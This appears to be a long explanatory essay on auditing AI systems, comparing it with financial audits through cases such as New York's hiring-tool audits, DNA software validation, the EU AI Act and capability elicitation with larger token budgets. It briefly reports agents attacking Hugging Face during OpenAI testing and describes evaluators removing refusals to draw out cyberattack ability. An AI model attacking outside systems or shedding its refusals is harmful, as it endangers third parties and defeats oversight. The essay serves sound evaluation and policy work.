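Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, based a research programme on the comparison with GAAP. The AI Disclosures Project, which he co-directs, began in 2024 with the aim of developing "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". In his founding essay, reprinted in the project's *One Year Later* (2025), O'Reilly argues that after the crash of 1929 the American Institute of Accountants, a private body, standardised existing practices rather than inventing new rules. Businesses had developed these practices over centuries to understand and control their own finances. He wanted AI companies to do likewise by registering their systems, sharing the measurements they already use to run them, agreeing on the best ones and eventually setting up an organisation to maintain the standards.

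In August 2025 the project said it still believed in the goal but "didn't get very far initially", because it had struggled to find a standard language for such a young technology. It had shifted its attention to telemetry (the logs and performance readings that companies already collect through internal dashboards) and protocols (the rules that AI systems and other software follow to exchange information). The project hopes to build disclosure into both.

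The shift is consistent with O'Reilly's history, since it begins with what companies already measure. But telemetry is part of the record an auditor examines, and it doesn't settle how to judge that record. A dashboard can show that a model refused 2% of requests last week without showing whether 2% was too many or too few. The two industries also have different incentives to measure, which the analogy leaves out. Merchants tracked profit because they wanted to know it, and investors later wanted to know it too. An AI company has commercial reasons to measure speed, cost and how often customers return, but weaker reasons to measure harm to people who are not its customers. The practices available for standardising may therefore be least developed where the public most wants assurance.

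Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that the current output of AI standards is actively harmful because the standards are multiplying, contradict each other and go out of date. Their example is AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that chained calls to a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Even OpenAI's fairly flexible evaluations of GPT-3.5 had not identified this use in advance, so a standard based on them would have had no test for it. Manheim and his co-authors want a permanent board that keeps revising the standards, with developers, auditors, governments and the people whom AI systems may harm taking part. It would cover the whole development process and the company's safety culture as well as the finished model.

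Proposed models for an AI standards board include the boards that write American and international accounting standards, and the US regulators of aviation and medicines. The accounting boards leave auditing standards to other bodies. An AI board would have to write the equivalents of both accounting and auditing standards, since neither exists for AI.

If a board often revised its criteria, it would be harder to compare this year's audit with last year's. Accounting standards change too, and companies then sometimes restate earlier figures, but a developer may be unable to rerun an old model under a new test. Getting developers to follow the criteria is a more serious problem. Companies follow the accounting board because the SEC recognises its standards and requires accounts that comply with them. Without similar backing, an AI board would add one more standard when Manheim and his co-authors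 already find too many.

### Why some services acquire agreed criteria

Accountants examine many things besides accounts, and only some of these services have settled criteria. Bauer, Boritz and colleagues (2021) searched the web between autumn 2020 and spring 2021 for *Cataloguing the Marketplace of Assurance Service Areas*, a study funded by Canada's accounting body. They identified 33 areas of such work, 20 of them related to technology. They found that companies mostly left assurance of AI systems to their internal auditors and got very little of it from outside.

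WebTrust for Certification Authorities has the most settled criteria in the catalogue. A certification authority issues the digital certificates that browsers use to check whether a website is genuine. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari accept an authority only if it has passed a WebTrust audit, and they warn visitors about sites with certificates from anyone else. Only about 100 authorities serve all the world's websites. Accounting firms perform the audits under licence from the Canadian body, so one organisation controls the criteria.

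Several standard-setters, some from outside accounting, were competing to set standards for reporting on companies' environmental and social performance. They differed in the independence and quality of evidence they required from the people applying their standards. The integrity of non-financial data was also unsettled. The American accountants' institute had published criteria for it, and an international standard partly overlapped with them, but few accounting firms offered to assess it.

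Bauer and colleagues leave it to later research to explain why generally accepted criteria emerge in some areas and not in others. Their cases suggest that a narrow subject and a powerful gatekeeper may help. WebTrust has a narrow subject, and browsers can shut out anyone who fails. The US Department of Defense is a similar gatekeeper in cybersecurity, because contractors may need a specific certificate to bid for its work. The accounting profession also once sold a WebTrust seal directly to ordinary websites, but no browser required it and the profession later abandoned it. The lack of a gatekeeper may explain why the seal failed, though there may be other reasons, such as its price.

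General-purpose AI has possible gatekeepers, such as insurers, cloud companies and government buyers, but an audit of it would lack a narrow subject. Browser makers need to know whether a certificate authority issues certificates properly, whereas buyers of a general-purpose model may want to know about medical errors, leaked secrets or help with cyberattacks, and each concern would need its own criteria.

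### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has made audits of some hiring tools compulsory while leaving some of the criteria open. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

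The law does prescribe a calculation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's "impact ratio" is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. Auditors must report such ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two. The law is somewhat like GAAP in this respect, because it defines a figure that everyone has to report.

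The local law sets no minimum for the ratio. US enforcement agencies have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discriminatory impact, but the local law doesn't adopt it. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may face a lawsuit under others. As Cen and Alur observe, the rules also let the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may leave out data from certain periods if it says so.

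The choice of data and metric can change the result considerably. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.9. But if another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women who didn't advance, the women's rate falls from 45% to 32% and the ratio to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues studied 44 published reports covering 116 audits, and found that most reported ratios that would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but that many tools could breach it once the missing data were considered. For tools that score applicants, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth can therefore report equal shares while interviewing almost no women.

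Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers can use the same software and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is covered. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They could not tell whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law by not posting an audit, because an employer might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might have an audit it had not published. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers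 that comply but not those that don't.

The published results looked good. Gerchick and colleagues report that the Wright team found 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct audit reports, and that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Employers may have fair tools, or they may publish only flattering audits. Wright and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, they cited forthcoming work suggesting that many hiring tools fall short of 0.8, and reasoned that lawyers may consider it less risky to break the local law than to publish evidence for a discrimination suit. The largest possible fine is $547,500 a year, and such a suit could cost far more. Deciding between the two explanations would require the unpublished audits.

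For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime, and blame undefined terms, lobbying that narrowed the law's scope, and the difficulty of getting data from employers and software vendors. The interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Some auditors declined to take part, and the big consulting firms were not doing this work at the time, so the sample may not represent everyone who has since entered the market.

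The state's own review came in December 2025. Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city's enforcement agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate reviews and poor handling of complaints. His office's statement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the agency has agreed to most of the review's recommendations.

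Careless enforcement therefore explains part of the failure, and better criteria would not have fixed that part. But the agency's job would have been easier if the law had defined its scope more clearly; even the Comptroller reported only "potential" violations.

### DNA software and a standard that everyone can meet

In forensic science, a recognised body wrote a standard, but its wording was the problem. Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the evidence fits two explanations: that a suspect contributed to the sample, or that someone else did. Before using the software on cases, a laboratory has to test it and establish which kinds of sample it works for. Since 2020 the standard for these tests has been ASB 018, from a standards board established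 by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences.

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared the standard, ASB 018, with all five test reports they could find in the only central public repository, more than 280 pages. They call the reports audits, although the laboratories, and in some cases apparently the software's developers, did the testing. In finance this would be closer to management checking its own controls. They split the standard into individual requirements, read each as permissively as possible, and looked for a passage that might satisfy it, and they found that all five reports could pass.

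They then compared the reports with the standard's stated goals. ASB 018 defines validation as testing against "predetermined specifications", but it does not require laboratories to write any down. Laboratories must "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of misjudging how many people contributed to a sample, and perform "sufficient" studies, but the standard sets no minimum number of studies. To check how much results varied from run to run, one laboratory used a single four-person sample and another used eight samples of different kinds.

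The reports show what this wording allows. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly linked people to a sample at rates of up to 1.3% and missed true contributors at rates of up to 16%, yet the report concluded that it had performed "as expected". The laboratory had set no figure beforehand, so readers can't tell what rate would have been unexpected. One of New York's reports said that false positives were "not a failure" of the software. None of the five reports used the errors to rule out using the software on particular kinds of DNA sample, although the standard's factsheet says that setting such limits is a purpose of the testing.

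Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst must estimate in a real case. In another of New York's reports, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and this caused some of the software's errors. A laboratory could test the software with correct inputs, study the effect of wrong inputs separately, and meet both requirements without measuring how accurate the software is when an analyst supplies the inputs.

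Judges have excluded results because a sample lay outside the range that a laboratory had tested. When a report states no limits, they lack that reason to exclude its results. In one federal case, the court counted compliance with recognised standards, including ASB standards, in favour of admitting the evidence. A standard that almost any report can meet may therefore increase confidence in the testing without improving it.

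The study has limits. Only one report claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three were older than the standard. All five concerned the same product, STRmix, which its makers say 91 US laboratories use. The researchers chose a permissive reading to find the widest possible gap, and a strict accreditation body might have failed some of the reports. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software. Still, the main finding depends on the text of the standard, which anyone can check.

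### Letting criteria grow out of practice

Defenders of early audits can point out that the United States also required financial reporting before accounting principles were settled. The laws of 1933 and 1934 required companies to report truthfully in a standard format but, as the AI Disclosures Project notes, left the details to the accountants. Several organisations refined the rules over the following decades, and the present standard-setter took over only in 1973. If Congress had insisted on settled principles first, investors might have waited 40 years for the required reports.

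New York's law offers some support for this view. The audits were flawed, but they gave Gerchick and colleagues a dataset to analyse and a basis for ten recommendations for future laws. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), practitioners used their experience with the law to propose audit criteria. They want each criterion to describe a condition that an auditor can observe or verify, so that the auditor can give an unambiguous opinion on whether the system meets it. Nobody could have based such proposals on experience if the city had waited for a perfect standard.

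But weak criteria can also become permanent. Critics of the four-fifths rule describe it as an arbitrary bureaucratic compromise with no empirical basis. It still became part of hiring practice, and software vendors and employers now have a strong incentive to aim for 0.8. In nine of the 17 interviews by Groves and colleagues, auditors called it a flawed target that they had to address for their clients, even though Local Law 144 doesn't mention it. The DNA laboratories were also slow to change. None of the three with reports from before 2020 had posted an updated one, although ASB 018 advises laboratories to review their earlier work. Some may have reviewed theirs without publishing the results.

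Accounting rules improved partly because failures became visible. When a company collapsed soon after a clean audit, investors knew how much they had lost and demanded changes. But a job applicant rejected by a biased AI tool usually never learns that the tool was biased. And if an audit is meant to prevent a catastrophe, waiting for a scandal to expose a bad criterion defeats the purpose. The history of accounting therefore gives more reason to expect AI audit criteria to improve for frequent, visible harms, such as faulty medical answers that doctors can report, than for rare and severe ones.

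Standards can partly protect against weak criteria before anyone agrees on the right ones. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards name who must do each task, set minimum activities and spell out the intermediate steps. The DNA laboratories could write down an acceptable error rate before testing and state afterwards which samples the software must not be used for. Similarly, an AI developer could publish its limit for the cyberattack claim, 5 successes in 100, before the students start. If a competitor chose 20 in 100, customers could see that its target was easier, provided both tests used the same kind of students, the same network and the same 40 hours.

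## Scope: no fixed intended use

A limit of 5 successful students in 100 would settle one question about one use of a model. The same model may also draft contracts, tutor children and summarise patients' notes, so someone has to decide which uses an audit should cover. Financial auditors rarely face that decision, because the boundaries of what they audit are already set.

### Subjects with boundaries

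The auditor of a furniture maker examines one company, one financial year and one set of statements. If the year ends on 31 December, a sale on 3 January belongs in the next audit, unless it reveals an error in the December figures. The auditor also knows that most readers of the opinion are investors and lenders who want to know about profits, assets and debts, and can therefore judge which errors would matter to them.

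The manufacturer's stated use limits what a ladder test has to cover, much as the financial year limits an audit. A laboratory that certifies a ladder for one person weighing up to 150 kilograms loads the rungs accordingly. It doesn't test whether the ladder can serve as a bridge, and the certificate doesn't cover that use.

Whether a product passes an audit can depend on how its purpose is worded. IQT Labs' *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* describes an audit of FakeFinder, a tool for detecting deepfakes. (IQT Labs is part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.) The tool relied on models whose training data contained only one kind of fake, the "face swap", which puts one person's face on another's body. Many of these models missed other kinds. IQT Labs notes that this would not have been a concern if the makers had advertised FakeFinder as a face-swap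 detector.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

EU legislators based the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems on product certification. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider, normally the company that puts it on the market, describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act then defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as predictable use outside that purpose. A conformity assessment, which checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, therefore has a specific use to assess. If a system is intended to rank job applicants, an assessor can check how well it ranks them.

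The definition of a general-purpose AI model mentions no purpose. Such a model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. By October 2026, standard-setters had published one official European standard for providers of AI systems, on quality management, but the European Commission had not yet asked them for any on general-purpose models.

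Both sets of rules can apply when a company sells a general-purpose model as a finished product, such as a chatbot. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that if the provider presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose, and the chatbot is a high-risk system. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The draft guidelines would not be binding, and the rules for high-risk systems only start to apply in December 2027.

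The proposal would stop companies from avoiding the rules by leaving the purpose vague, but it would give assessors an awkward job. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law. If a chatbot's purpose includes all of them, its "performance" is its ability to do each one, so each needs its own tests. The provider can avoid this by clearly excluding the high-risk uses in all its materials, so that both the product and the assessment cover fewer uses. A customer who then adapts the chatbot to rank job applicants may take on the provider's legal duties.

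### Ten thousand prompts without a failure

Suppose an auditor sends a model 10,000 prompts and finds no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 10,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, by the same 3/n rule that applies to a clean log.

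The bound only holds for prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test prompts, meaning the same mixture of subjects, languages and intentions. An auditor of invoices can meet this condition because the ledger lists every invoice for the year, and nobody can add a new kind of invoice to a past year. If a company issued 200,000 invoices last year and a random sample of 10,000 contains no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 60 invoices are wrong. Real audits use much smaller samples, but the reasoning is the same.

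An auditor of a general-purpose model has no such list. Suppose 9,900 of the test prompts were office tasks in English and 100 were medical questions in Swahili. For users who send the same mixture, the bound is 3 in 10,000. A clinic in Tanzania that asks only medical questions in Swahili can rely on just the 100 relevant prompts, so its bound is about 3 in 100. The test provides no bound for a Finnish lawyer whose kind of question it didn't include.

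A larger test might not help the clinic. Adding a million office tasks in English would lower the overall bound to about 3 in a million but leave the clinic's at 3 in 100. A random sample from the developer's logs would not help either if the developer recorded them before the clinic signed up.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test with the right prompts can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence of the property the test is supposed to measure. An arithmetic exam loses validity if many pupils fail because they can't read the instructions.

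*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a method of scoring them. The benchmarks came from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored them. Almost all the papers had a weakness in at least one of these areas or in the claims they made.

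About 78% of the papers defined the property they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions, such as those of "harmlessness", were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues also treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling to choose any of their items. More than a quarter relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, on which language models do worse.

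The review has limits. When two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately well. A benchmark without published evidence of validity may still be valid. The review also covered only academic papers, and an auditor's own tests could be better or worse.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks said to measure the same property rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge generally did, but safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly. Among bias benchmarks, for example, the correlation between two rankings was frequently close to zero or negative, so a model's place in one ranking was a poor guide to its place in the other.

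BBQ, a common test of bias, shows how this can happen. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. In the experiment, accuracy on BBQ tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked the other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

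They caution that weak agreement does not prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like bias may have several separate parts and depend on the task, the user and the setting. But this doesn't make the auditor's job easier, because if safety has many separate parts, a good score on one is poor evidence about the others.

A stated purpose makes validity easier to check. If a tool predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month, an auditor can wait a month and compare its test scores with what happened. The "safety" of a general-purpose model has no single outcome to compare with a score.

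### Auditing each application

An auditor can limit the scope by choosing one use of the model. IQT Labs advises auditors to "audit the use case, not (just) the model", and followed this advice when it audited RoBERTa, an early language model. The auditors imagined an intelligence analyst using the model to find the names of people and organisations in a large body of text. They could then consider how a missed name would affect the analyst's work, for example by making an intelligence assessment less accurate. Without that task, they could have counted the missed names but not judged how many were too many. They also tested the software around the model and found that a flaw in a common tool for accessing it let them view or change files that should have been hidden.

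IQT Labs carried out this audit and two others between June 2021 and January 2023, on tools that each had a fairly narrow use. The same approach would take a lot of labor for a model with thousands of business customers. If 10,000 customers each needed an audit that took one person two weeks, the audits would take about 400 years of work, and much of it would repeat the same tests on the same model.

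The customers also have little control over the model they build on. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 works on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. They warn that businesses may have to answer for failures in technology they barely control, and that it remains unclear how far a business can modify a model before the AI Act makes the business responsible. As an example of this dependence, they cite Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. More than 60 accounts were affected, and Belo could appeal only through an online form.

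Methods for auditing whole applications are also immature. Nearly two thirds of the works that Davis and colleagues reviewed propose or discuss an approach rather than apply an existing one. They also cite a finding that 57.3% of responsible AI measures examine the model and only 3% examine the full system.

Application audits leave out any use that nobody has set up as an application. A person who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a computer virus isn't using a hiring tool or a medical product, so no business customer would have commissioned an audit of that use. Nor would an application audit have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. A business can take responsibility for its own application, but only the developer can do so for these other uses.

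### Auditing the model for severe risks

Developers' safety frameworks start from a short list of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, rather than from an intended use. The frameworks are company policies on how to test for those risks and which safeguards to apply. An auditor who follows such a list doesn't need to know what each customer does, because help with a biological weapon is unacceptable in both a tutoring app and a coding tool, so one audit can serve every customer. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach with its category of "systemic risk", which covers large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

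A short list of risks takes less work to test but leaves gaps. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks they want auditors to cover into four categories, and compare how far companies' policies and recent rules include them. Those rules include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are US state laws on frontier AI, and the Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

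| Risk | Companies' policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or fraud | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting important files | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security, such as theft of a model | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Social effects, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot | Partly | Not included | Partly |

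To test their categories, Brundage and colleagues went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every incident except those that did little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. This is reasonable evidence that the categories cover harms people notice. It is weaker evidence for slow changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, which Brundage and colleagues deliberately exclude from their framework.

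A fixed list can also miss new dangers. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen places assessments on a scale from exploratory, in which testers look for any kind of harm, to specific, in which they check one precise claim. Her example of a specific assessment is New York's audit of hiring tools. People can compare its results across companies, but it is poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. She thinks no single kind of assessment can meet every goal.

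The largest gap in testing is ordinary error. A model could pass every test for weapons and cyberattack risks and still recommend the wrong dose of a medicine or misread a contract. The hospital or law firm using the model would then be responsible for checking it, often with no more access than any other customer.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the company as the most important unit, which is also the closest match to a financial audit. They are worried about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part of the company they examined and wrong about the risk from the company as a whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

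- The auditor examines the main public product, while a riskier internal model with broader permissions goes unexamined.
- The auditor tests the model with one set of filters and tools, but customers get a different set, or the developer changes it later.
- A model that refuses harmful requests in a simple chat still causes harm as part of an agent that carries out many steps.
- The public service is secure but the stored model is not, so a thief can copy the model and run it without the safeguards.

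The attack on Hugging Face supports the first concern. An unreleased research model ran most of the agents, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have examined that model.

Auditors would examine an AI company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions about safety and security, which would require a wide range of expertise. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* cites guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues, which call for experts in fields from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety. They also want audits to examine the incentives inside AI companies. California has yet to decide how much an audit should cover. A group of experts is due to advise the state in November 2026 on whether to set standards for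 an adequate AI audit.

A company audit makes it easier to find someone responsible. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assign four tasks: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and providing assurance about that work. An auditor can ask who is responsible for each task and whether they have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do it.

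However, an audit of the developer covers only what the developer controls. It might find excellent management and safeguards even though a hospital using the model gives it incomplete records and lets tired staff accept its suggestions without reading them. The hospital is responsible for those failures, and an auditor who works only at the developer would not see them.

### The comparison with conglomerates

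Financial auditors also deal with very diverse subjects. A conglomerate may make jet engines, insure cars and own television channels, but its auditor can still give an opinion because that opinion covers only whether the group's accounts present its finances fairly. It does not cover the safety of the engines or the quality of the programmes. Other auditors may examine some of the subsidiaries. An AI auditor could similarly limit its claim, reporting that one version of a model, with its standard safeguards, gave trained testers no substantial help with a particular kind of weapon during tests in June.

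This is a good argument that generality alone doesn't make an audit impossible. But the conglomerate's limited opinion is useful to investors partly because money can be added up. If the group loses 50 million on engines and earns 80 million on insurance, it has made 30 million, and investors in the group want to know that total. An AI model's results don't combine this way, so eighty million good answers about tax don't cancel out one that helps someone make a pathogen.

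Most customers also use only a small part of what a model can do, so the value of a limited claim depends on who reads it. A government worried about weapons could use the June result almost directly, if it trusted the testers. An insurer could use it to help price the risk of a catastrophe, but would learn little about the frequent small losses that may cost it more. The clinic in Tanzania would learn almost nothing about how well the model answers medical questions in Swahili, and might wrongly take "audited" to mean the model was fit for its patients.

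An airline that buys the conglomerate's engines learns just as little about them from the financial audit. The auditor can safely leave engine safety out because an aviation regulator has separately certified the engines for a stated use. In the EU, a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model will have to go through its own conformity assessment once the high-risk rules apply. But for many other uses of the same model, nobody is responsible for examining what the limited audit leaves out.

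## Testing: results depend on the auditor's skill

In the June test, trained testers got no substantial help with a weapon from the model. A government that relies on this result is also relying on the testers' skill, because another team with better prompts and an extra month might have got help from the same model. Financial auditors vary in skill too, but the bank balance they check is the same whoever checks it, while an AI model's score depends partly on what the testers do to the model.

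### Getting a model to show its full ability

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can break into a copy of a company's network. The simplest test is to ask it once, in plain English, to break in. If the model fails, the auditor can't tell whether it lacks the ability or had a poor chance to use it. So the auditor next has to try to draw out whatever ability the model has, which is called elicitation.

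Auditors usually start with prompts, which are the easiest to change, and then add tools. A prompt can tell the model to plan ahead, split the job into smaller tasks and check each result. With a command line, the model can run a command and read the error message instead of guessing what the command would do. The harness passes those results back to the model. When the record of the work grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness can replace the older parts with a summary. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also suggests generating several answers and choosing the best, or having copies of the model criticise one another's work.

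The number of attempts alone can change a test's result. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in fifty. Whether fifty is a fair number depends on the threat. A hacker can keep trying and see when an attack has worked, but a patient who asks about a dose usually acts on the first answer.

Feedback between attempts can also affect results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Resubmission raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when testers told the models whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't.

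The auditor also has to set a computing budget, usually a limit on the tokens the model may read and write. With enough access, the auditor can then train the model further on similar tasks. The last step is to test a version that doesn't refuse, because a refusal counts as a failure even if the model can do the task.

METR (2024) published guidelines for deciding which failures to take seriously. A failure is classed as "spurious" if a small fix would remove it. Examples include a bug that cuts off the instructions and an ethical refusal, which a little more training would probably remove. Under the guidelines, evaluators should fix such failures and rerun the task, or count it as a success. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A third group covers habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking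 every step carefully, which can use up the budget. METR described the scheme as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

Two competent evaluators could sort the same failures differently. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly from one model or task to another. It also cites research in which better elicitation improved results by as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have.

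### One success and any number of failures

The logic is easier to see in symbols. Let M be all the methods that anyone could use on a model, T the methods the auditor tried, and s(m) the score that method m produces. Because T is part of M,

max s(m) over T ≤ max s(m) over M.

The auditor's best score is therefore a lower bound on the best score anyone could get. If three methods score 20%, 35% and 50%, the auditor reports 50%. A fourth method that scores 80% would raise the result, but no additional method can lower it.

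One success therefore proves that a model can break into a particular network, but proving that it can't would require ruling out every method in M. A thousand failures show only that the methods in T didn't work. Many of the safety claims that people want audited are negative claims like this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says that a claim about what a model can do, without details of the elicitation, is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

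A financial auditor looking for unrecorded sales also has to show that there are none, but the warehouse has a finite number of shipping papers to check. Nobody has a complete list of the methods in M, and people keep inventing new ones.

The lower bound holds for true scores, but luck can push a measured score above the true one. Suppose an auditor tries 20 methods on 100 tasks, and each method has a true success rate of 40%. By chance alone, the highest of the 20 measured scores will average about 49%. METR's guidelines reduce this problem by having evaluators develop their methods on one set of tasks and report the score on another. The lower bound also requires genuine successes, and a model may have memorised the answers or found a way around the task.

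An auditor can still make a useful negative claim by stating how much effort went into the test. If the likely attackers are a few criminals with $50,000, and a team with ten times their money and skill got nowhere, that is good evidence that the criminals would fail too, but much weaker evidence that a foreign intelligence service would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies partly on whether their elicitation matches what potential attackers could do. One company scored 75% for linking the two and naming techniques such as further training and teams of agents. The reviewers wanted to know what resources it assumed attackers would have and how much computing it had used for the further training.

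### The computing budget

Raising the token limit is the form of elicitation whose effect is easiest to measure, because the auditor can keep everything else the same. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results as time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. When AISI raised the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

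The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change. In May 2026 the longest task in this set took 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so the estimate probably extends beyond anything AISI tested. Still, the token budget clearly decided some individual results. One test simulated an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In an earlier comparison on this and a second simulated network, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

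Other subjects respond differently. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, compared the budgets that evaluators typically use with much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
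| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because their typical budgets were already large. HealthBench is the clearest case of a model being limited by its ability rather than its token budget, at least with this harness. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack.

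This suggests a stopping rule. If the score is still rising when the token budget runs out, the auditor should report it as a lower bound. If using ten times as many tokens barely raises the score, the auditor has a reason to stop adding tokens, although a different harness might still raise it. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on a similar basis.

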